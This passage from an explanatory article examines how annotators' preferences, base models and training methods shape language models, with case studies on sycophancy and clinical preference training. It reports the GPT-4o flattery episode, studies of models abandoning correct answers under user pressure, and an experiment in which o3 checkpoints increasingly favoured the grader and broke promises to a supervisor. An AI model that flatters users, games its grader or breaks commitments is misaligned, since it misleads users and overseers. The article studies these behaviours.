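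The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each model on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. In each preference pair, the higher-rated answer was the chosen one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

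Averaged over the seven models, emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. All three differences were statistically significant, so changing only the annotators changed the models.

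The judge marked emotional awareness as present or absent, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the model without fine-tuning, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was more than half that gain. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.243, and the gap between women and men was about a seventh of that reduction.

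Training on different groups' ratings of one quality did not produce significant differences in the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored about the same on emotional awareness as models trained on men's. However, models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, and models trained only on emotional-awareness ratings became about 0.15 less toxic. The two qualities are clearly linked in these models, and a small difference between groups could have gone undetected.

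### Why higher ratings led to lower scores

Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Lenient rating could explain this. Suppose a strict group gives an attentive answer 5 and a merely polite one 2, while a generous group gives both 5. The attentive answer becomes the chosen answer under the strict group's ratings, but the two answers tie under the generous group's. Leniency would also fit the toxicity result, since men rated the answers as less toxic and training on their ratings produced more toxic models.

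Uniform leniency would not change the preference pairs, however, because a group that added one point to every rating would leave the answers in the same order. To change the pairs, leniency has to squeeze answers together at the top of the scale or vary from person to person. Variation between people could matter a great deal here, because each participant rated only five of the 1,761 items. Different people probably rated the two answers in a pair, and the chosen answer may simply have had the more lenient rater.

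Another possible explanation is that the groups have different ideas of emotional awareness. Participants read a short definition of it as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, but people can reasonably disagree about which answers do that. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of White and liberal participants, a model could learn exactly what Black participants value and score lower because of it.

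If leniency is the cause, asking annotators to compare two answers directly should help. If the judge's standard is the cause, the lower-scoring model may suit its own annotators better, and a developer who picks models by the judge's score would add preference risk at the evaluation stage. Asking people from both groups to rate both models' answers, without telling them which model wrote each one, would help show which explanation is right.

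### Handling disagreement mattered more than gender

Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the toxicity ratings from the whole annotator pool. The table compares each resulting model with the model before fine-tuning, using the same toxicity measure as the comparison between women and men. The label counts are calculated from the numbers of items and ratings, and the last count assumes that people disagreed about toxicity as often as they disagreed in general.

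| Toxicity ratings used for training | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 5,475 | −0.225 |
| All ratings, binary scale without neutral ratings | Fewer than 5,475 | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each item | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each item | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's label for each item | 1,761 | −0.146 |
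| Only items with full consensus | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping all the ratings also gives the model about three times as many labels, which might have helped by itself. Averaging the ratings produces one label per item, just as majority voting does, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. The number of labels therefore probably explains little of the gap.

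Averaging also hides disagreement, since an average of 3 doesn't show whether the raters agreed, but it keeps some of the strength of each person's judgement. If three people rate an answer 1, 4 and 5, the average rounds to 3. Under majority voting, no rating wins, so the researchers' tie-breaking rule picks one of the three at random. With about three raters and five options, such ties must have been common, which probably explains why majority voting did little better than using a single rater. A developer with so few raters per item should average their scores or keep them all.

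Full consensus did worst, but it also left by far the fewest labels, so we can't tell from this experiment whether unanimous items are worse for training or there were too few of them. The binary scale result also needs some caution, because the researchers made that scale by converting five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones. People who face a yes-or-no question from the start might answer differently.

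On this measure, averaging instead of majority voting changed toxicity by 0.071, about twice as much as choosing women instead of men as annotators (0.035). Using the five-point scale instead of the binary one changed it by 0.044. A developer who recruits annotators carefully but then takes a majority vote could lose more than the recruitment gained.

This doesn't mean that the choice of annotators matters less in general. Better handling of ratings helps a model learn the preferences of whichever annotators were recruited. If they share a preference that harms users, keeping all their ratings may well teach the model that preference more effectively. The comparison also covers only toxicity and gender. Ali and colleagues did not test aggregation on emotional awareness, where the choice of annotators made up a larger share of the total effect.

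In their last experiment they compared DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. When trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO's improvements were 0.020 and 0.029. DPO trained on toxicity alone had reduced toxicity more, by 0.243. The comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the paper defines GRPO's reward through human ratings, but GRPO learns from new answers that no participant had rated.

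### How far the result carries

All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so they are not seven independent tests of the annotators. The significance tests show that the differences are consistent across models, but not that new groups of annotators would produce them again. This matters most for the comparison by ethnicity, where each side can have used at most about 690 ratings because the study had 138 Black participants. A useful control would split one group at random, train a model on each half and measure how much the two models differ. If random halves of the White participants also produced models that differed by 0.046, the difference by ethnicity would mean little.

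Members of the same group often disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A person's group is therefore a poor guide to their ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to predict individual raters' judgements, where adding demographic descriptions did not help. A difference between group averages can still affect a model trained on hundreds of ratings, but hiring one or two people from a group won't reliably represent its average view. Five ratings per person are also too few to distinguish a lasting taste from a passing judgement.

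The AI judge is another weak point. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would mostly make real differences look smaller. But if the judge consistently preferred one group's style, it could create a difference or reverse one, and checking 50 answers isn't enough to rule that out when the differences are about five percentage points.

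All seven models were small and uncensored, so training had a lot of toxicity to reduce. A commercial assistant that has already had safety training starts out less toxic, so the choice of annotators might change its toxicity score less. Every prompt concerned gender, and the participants came from two rich Western countries. The study shows that differences between annotators can affect a model through ordinary training, but its figures don't establish how large the effect would be for a medical assistant or for users in Lagos.

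Another approach is to vary who writes the training text. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, a model with eleven add-ons, each trained only on text by one demographic group, such as Germans, conservatives or old people. Writing gives people much more room to express their views than rating someone else's answer does, so OpinionGPT can't show how much influence preference labels have.

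### Whose opinions finished reward models favour

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can still compare its opinions with those of different groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) did this for seven open reward models from five developers, using Pew Research Center survey questions and the conversations in PRISM. For the survey questions, Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

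How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less so for ethnicity (0.30). The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

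This result is surprising if reward models simply copy their annotators' views, since most annotators in the known early pools were university graduates. The method may explain part of it. Reward scores have no fixed scale, and the percentages calculated from them depend on the scale. With two possible answers, scores of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%, while scores of 10 and 0 become almost 100% and 0%. A reward model with small gaps between its scores will therefore produce nearly even percentages and match whichever group is most divided. Until this explanation is ruled out, developers can't conclude from the study that reward models favour the views of less-educated Southerners.

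Elle also tested whether the reward models preferred stereotyped answers and found that some often did but others did not. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably bring its scores closer to that group's, and most models matched people better without the instruction. A developer probably can't correct for a narrow annotator pool just by describing the missing people in a prompt.

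Elle did not vary the annotators, so the study can't establish where the models' opinions came from. Models from five developers might resemble one another because their annotators were alike, because they shared preference data, or because their base models were trained on much the same text.

### The base model as a rival cause

The last possibility is a serious alternative to the claim that annotators are responsible. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared four models from two families with human annotators on four content-moderation datasets. The models consistently differed from the same demographic groups, and the researchers suspected that the pretraining text was the cause. But all four models had also gone through instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages.

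*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence, because it compares reward models trained with identical preference data and settings on two different open base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work on two reward models that a single developer had built from the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

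The same pattern appeared across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement more, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships more. Christian and colleagues also found this difference in the underlying language models, before any instruction tuning or reward training.

Preference data reduced the difference but did not always remove it. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank early in training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 pairs largely closed it, but a gap remained between both models and a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the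 base model. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but a model trained on only a few thousand labels will probably keep many of its base model's values.

In RLHF, the base model can therefore influence the result through both the reference model and the reward model. Reducing beta weakens only the influence through the reference model.

These findings do not invalidate the result from Ali and colleagues, who measured how much different annotators change a model. Christian and colleagues measured how much of pretraining's influence remains afterward. When two copies of the same model are trained on different people's ratings, pretraining can explain why both share a tendency that neither group of annotators wanted, but it can't explain why the copies behave differently.

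*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares models from five families before and after tuning, which might seem easier than training the same model on different annotators. Its prompts contain misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer. The base model gave in to these cues about as often as the tuned one only in the Qwen family, so tuning appears to have caused the problem in the other four.

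That conclusion may be wrong, because tuning can also bring out a tendency the model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. On one version of the test for that bias, the base models OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After each had its usual instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Someone comparing the scores before and after tuning would attribute both changes to the tuning data.

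Itzhak and colleagues then also tuned each base model on the other's dataset, training every combination three times with different random seeds. Most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models positive ones, whichever dataset they had learned from. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same tuning data did. The grouping was loose, though, scoring 0.10 by base model and 0.03 by tuning data on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfectly separate groups. The datasets contained example answers to instructions, not preference labels, so the relative influence of base model and tuning data could differ for RLHF or DPO.

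The optimisation step may also add to a difference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Meta using pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the gap in quality between answers to the two versions. The reward model also scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. These findings don't show whether that tendency came from annotators or pretraining, but they do show that a gap in the finished assistant can be larger than the one in the labels.

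A swap like the one that Itzhak and colleagues made, with annotator groups in place of instruction datasets, would separate the influence of annotators from that of pretraining. Let $Y_{bg}$ be the score of base model $b$ after training on labels from group $g$, with two of each:

$$\text{annotator effect}=\frac{(Y_{11}-Y_{12})+(Y_{21}-Y_{22})}{2},\qquad \text{base-model effect}=\frac{(Y_{11}-Y_{21})+(Y_{12}-Y_{22})}{2}$$

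Suppose the score is the percentage of headache answers that mention the warning signs. The first base model reaches 70% with nurses' labels and 50% with office workers' labels, and the second reaches 40% and 20%. The annotator effect is then 20 percentage points and the base-model effect is 30. If the second model had reached 40% with either group's labels, the annotator effect would average 10 points, but hiring nurses instead of office workers would raise only the first model's score.

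Ali and colleagues used most of this design when they trained seven base models on each group's ratings. A stronger version would recruit at least two separate samples from each group and repeat the training with several random seeds, to show how much the results vary by chance. It would also have people from each group judge the finished models, and it would use tens of thousands of preference pairs, because the base model's influence shrinks as the amount of data grows.

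## Signs of annotator preferences in general assistants

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT with different annotators, so they have to infer the cause of a behaviour from the finished assistant. To attribute the behaviour to annotators, they need evidence that annotators favoured it and that training passed the preference on. They also have to consider other causes, especially the pretraining text. No public case fully meets this standard, but some come much closer than others.

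### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering in late April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind many of its answers. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please users by praising them, and also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company was concerned enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

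The annotators in this case were the users. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

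A modest change in weights could cause this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall if the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, and 0.06 higher if it has 45%. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that flatters half the time, the optimal model would flatter 35% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second.

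The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it removed all the changes at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and included no comparison with a version trained without that data. The company's two accounts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of training and blames too much focus on short-term feedback, while the second says the update introduced an additional reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who took this to be the first such reward and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

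OpenAI's test results for the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

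The company then said it would block releases over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction.

Recruiting more annotators probably wouldn't have prevented the episode, because a thumbs-up records how an answer seems when someone reads it. In the headache example, a user might approve of the soothing answer at once and learn only weeks later that the painkillers were causing the headaches. Even feedback from the model's own users can therefore train it to do things that harm them.

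### Agreeing with the user

Researchers had documented milder forms of this behaviour well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

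"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness data, which came mostly from about 20 crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, although annotators also favoured truthful answers.

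The crowdworkers held these conversations themselves, so an answer that matched the user's views normally matched the annotator's. They were often rewarding agreement with themselves, as ChatGPT users may do when they click the thumbs buttons.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a difference that small could have a large effect. If agreeing answers won 56% of comparisons, their share would rise from 50% to about 92% at a beta of 0.1, according to the formula for the optimum. In practice, when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the reward model also favoured other qualities.

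The researchers found clearer evidence by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. The reward model selected more truthful answers when they added a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. In a separate test, people and reward models tended to prefer correct answers to well-written ones that confirmed a user's mistake, but not reliably.

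These findings support a link from annotators' preferences to sycophancy, but the steps in between are less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that earlier work often did not establish whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both increased sycophancy.

Pretraining is the main alternative explanation and accounts for part of the behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They put claims such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how far each claim moved the model's probabilities, separately from how strongly the model had favoured its own answer.

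This distinction can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over B by 1 point on a log-odds scale, and the user's claim moves it 1.5 points towards B, so it switches to B. A tuned model that starts out favouring the right answer by 4 points and moves 3 points towards B keeps the right answer, even though the claim moved it twice as far. Counting only changed answers would make the tuned model look less open to influence.

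Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and that a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable person's. Annotators therefore can't be the original source of this behaviour, though their choices may strengthen or weaken it. But when a user objected during a conversation without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers. Every tuned version abandoned correct answers, whether firmly or loosely held, more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

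This second kind of sycophancy seems to arise after pretraining. Annotators' choices influence the model at that stage, but so do the example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting findings on when it begins. One found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while another found that this behavior increased mainly during preference training.

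The 13 versions have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results can't show how often the leading commercial assistants of 2026 give way. OpenAI evidently still considers flattery a problem, since its 2026 guide for contractors tells them to look out for it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. Some users may think a model is being polite when it gives way, which would make them more likely to reward it.

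### "Delve" and other overused words

Between 2020 and 2024, the word "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 word forms that suddenly became more common in abstracts without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused. One proposed cause of the overuse is that hurried annotators treat such words as a sign of good writing, so training makes the model use them more.

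Juzek and Ward first looked for other causes. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which counts against the pretraining text as the source. They then compared the base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable to the chat version than to the base version, and the difference was smaller for abstracts written by people. This suggests that something in the later training mattered, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of annotators' preferences, or even the use of the 21 words.

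Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers suspect that some participants had learned to associate the word with AI.

Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), used a better method. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue thousands of abstracts, and found which words the tuned version used more. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They then had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts, removed any that contained the most notorious AI words, and made 30 pairs of similar length. One text in each pair had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the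 other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and excluded nearly half for not paying attention, going too fast or not finishing the survey. The remaining participants chose the text with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Training could amplify a preference that small, but the evidence for the preference itself is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and texts, but it tests whether the rate is above zero rather than whether it differs from 50%. The standard error in that analysis is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 49% to 55%, so participants may have had no preference.

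The results for "nuanced" don't fit the explanation well either. Its frequency increased more than any other word's, yet participants chose the texts containing it only 46.6% of the time. They may have distrusted the word because they associated it with AI writing, a reason the annotators who trained the first chatbots wouldn't have had.

A popular version of the explanation attributes the overused words to annotators in particular African countries. Juzek and Ward trace one form of it to a 2024 article in which Alex Hern suggested that "delve" might be more common in the English of annotators in countries such as Nigeria. They checked a collection of texts in different varieties of English and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. This test is weak because most varieties had only about a million words of text. "Delve" appeared less than once per million words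 even in PubMed abstracts from 2020, so it could easily be missing from such a sample by chance.

The 2025 experiment can't support the claim about Africa either, because it had no comparison group from another region. Its participants may have favoured the words because of their dialect, their age or the effort of judging unfamiliar science quickly. The little information available about OpenAI's annotators also suggests that many came from outside Africa. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeat a figure that half were Filipino or Bangladeshi, close to the 44% in InstructGPT's survey of 19 labelers. Neither figure establishes who trained later versions of ChatGPT.

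A word can also spread because of a reward meant for something else, as "goblin" did through OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality option. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), answers in that style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without them. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, perhaps partly because training reused the model's own writing. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for "delve" because they can't see the rewards.

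### Political and social opinions

Annotators might pass on their opinions as well as their tastes in style. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, and compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The base models were closest to groups such as moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. The tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so tuning doesn't always produce this shift.

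Santurkar and colleagues noted a resemblance to InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and university-educated. All the models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, and almost none of the labelers were that old. But the resemblance is loose, since the published survey of labelers doesn't cover income or politics, and many of its respondents weren't American. Santurkar and colleagues warn that their method can't be said to reveal the makeup of the annotator pool, because the annotators and data behind OpenAI's products are not public.

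Tuning also made the model a worse match for both very liberal and very conservative Americans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.768 with very liberal Americans and 0.772 with very conservative ones, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.711 and 0.661. The tuned model was closer to the liberals than to the conservatives. One likely reason both scores fell is that text-davinci-003 usually gave a single answer more than 99% of the probability, while people in any political group disagree with one another. RLHF could produce such one-sided answers by exaggerating small majorities among annotators, even if the annotator pool had no strong political leaning.

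Christian and colleagues later showed that a reward model can keep some of its base model's values, so an assistant's opinions seem an even less reliable guide to its annotators' preferences. Neither their study nor Elle's comparison of open reward models establishes whose opinions the leading commercial assistants of 2026 express.

### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what will earn a high score, whoever or whatever assigns it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, investigated this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

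A model that does what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained a copy of each model version on invented documents in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. For example, the documents might claim that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If both copies then tend to use the style they associate with the grader, the model is following the grader. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and a fictional EU law, and ran comparisons that left the grader out.

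Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were reversed. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

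This result concerns a model's tendency to satisfy whatever grades it. The grader in the documents is an automated process that scores code, so the experiment provides no evidence that annotators' preferences reached o3. The same tendency would increase preference risk if a model tried to satisfy a reward model trained on annotators' choices. The model might then give an answer because annotators would probably like it, even though its own reasoning had identified the answer as wrong. Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

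### How firmly each case is tied to annotators

Of these signs, agreement with the user is the most strongly linked to annotators, because researchers can see a preference for it both in the labels and in a reward model trained partly on human choices. The link is stronger for backing down when a user objects than for deferring to claims in the prompt, because base models already defer to such claims.

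The GPT-4o episode ranks second. OpenAI could inspect the reward signals and considered users' feedback a likely contributor, but nobody outside the company can check how much that feedback contributed. Comparing the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal could move this case to first place.

Overused vocabulary comes third. Tuned models clearly use some words far more than base models do, but the evidence that annotators prefer those words is barely distinguishable from chance. Political and social opinions come fourth, because the link is inferred from a resemblance between a model's answers and a few facts about 19 labelers. The claim about African annotators is weaker still, since neither vocabulary study compared annotators from different regions on the same texts. The o3 experiment is the best controlled of these studies, but it comes last because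 it didn't involve any annotators.

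## Training medical assistants on clinicians' preferences

Some developers of medical models publish far more about their annotators than OpenAI does about ChatGPT's, so it is easier to see whose judgement was used in training. These developers usually take an open general-purpose model, fine-tune it on medical questions and answers, and then apply DPO or reinforcement learning. Clinicians may choose between two answers, mark which answer is correct, or edit the rubric that an AI judge uses to score answers. Other clinicians only evaluate the finished models.

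### What DPO adds to clinical tasks

Many clinical tasks have a fairly clear right answer, and it isn't obvious that preference training helps with those. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, using two small open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They gave each model supervised fine-tuning, then trained the best resulting version further with DPO. The table gives the scores before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

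| Task | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (share correct) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries of hospital notes (out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Recognising a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |

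DPO helped both models with exam questions, summaries and deciding whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply to a patient. It helped only Llama with judging urgency. It added nothing for urinary infections, where the rule was simple and supervised fine-tuning had already made both models nearly perfect. Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO is better for vague criteria because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. The DPO models also had a second round of training on the same examples, which could explain some of the gain, although the researchers chose the length of each run by looking for where improvement levelled off.

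Very little of this data records a clinician preferring one answer to another. GPT-4 wrote the infection cases, and three board-certified physicians edited them. For the exam questions, the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random. For the summaries of synthetic hospital notes, the chosen text always came from GPT-4 and the rejected text from an older Llama model. GPT-4 then scored the results, so part of that small improvement may come from GPT-4 scoring text in its own style more highly.

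The study used real patient messages from Stanford's clinics. One of the paper's authors, a physician, sorted 2,400 of them, and the team dropped those that were ambiguous or needed no reply. That left 1,800, including the 200 in the test set. Llama's F1 for choosing who replies rose from 0.58 to 0.74, which means it got better at sorting clear-cut messages the way this physician would. A colleague who passes more messages to doctors might have scored the same model lower.

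### ClinAlign's rubrics

For *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team led by the Chinese company Ant Group recruited 111 physicians, who worked mainly on rubrics. The team took 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, from public preference datasets such as Chatbot Arena's. For each question, three physicians chose between the answers by majority vote. GPT-5.1 then used the question, both answers and the physicians' choice to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until both agreed.

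The team also worked with physicians to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as telling a layperson calmly when a symptom might be serious and where to get help. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions that no physician had reviewed. In training, an AI judge scored the model's answers against the rubrics, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which Ali and colleagues also tried, raised the scores.

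The main test was the hard portion of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, in which an AI grader checks answers against criteria that physicians wrote. ClinAlign's 30-billion-parameter model scored 33.4%, up from 15.0% before training. OpenAI's o3 scored 31.6%, and Baichuan-M2, another medical model, scored 34.7%.

Tests on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model give some idea of where the gain came from. It scored 5.2% before training and 21.2% after training on GPT-5.1's uncorrected drafts. The physicians' corrections brought it to 22.9%, the principles to 24.4%, and the principles with the extra questions to 27.2%. The corrections added only 1.7 points on this test, and a repeat of the training might not reproduce that gap. They added more on HealthBench as a whole (from 46.9% to 51.0%), but on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model scored lower after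 training on the corrected rubrics (81.7%) than on the drafts (85.3%).

The experiment measures the effect of the physicians' editing but not of their choices, because it has no version without physicians. GPT-5.1 was told which answer they preferred when it wrote the drafts, so a small effect from editing doesn't mean the physicians hardly mattered.

### Two Meditrons and Aloe

Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) in Switzerland collected its clinicians' judgements for a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV. According to the hospital's project page, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 realistic cases and gave over 12,500 evaluations, which the hospital used both to align the model and to assess it. The hospital reports significant improvements on 11 qualities, including safety and fairness, and performance comparable to leading proprietary systems, but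 its summary gives no effect sizes. Carra's (2026) slides on the same work, *Keeping humans in the loop*, list 231 experts and 3,394 cases and describe the paper as under review, so the counts may still change.

The same group of clinicians supplied the training data and evaluated the model, so any habit they share would have raised its score. This matters less than usual if the model is used only in Lausanne. Carra lists adaptation to the local context among the reasons for building a model in-house, and the hospital's own staff are sensible annotators for that purpose. But they are a narrow group if a developer in another country trains on the published dataset. MOOVE, the platform that collected the judgements, also gathers them from clinicians elsewhere, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) uses that larger collection to compare preference with safety.

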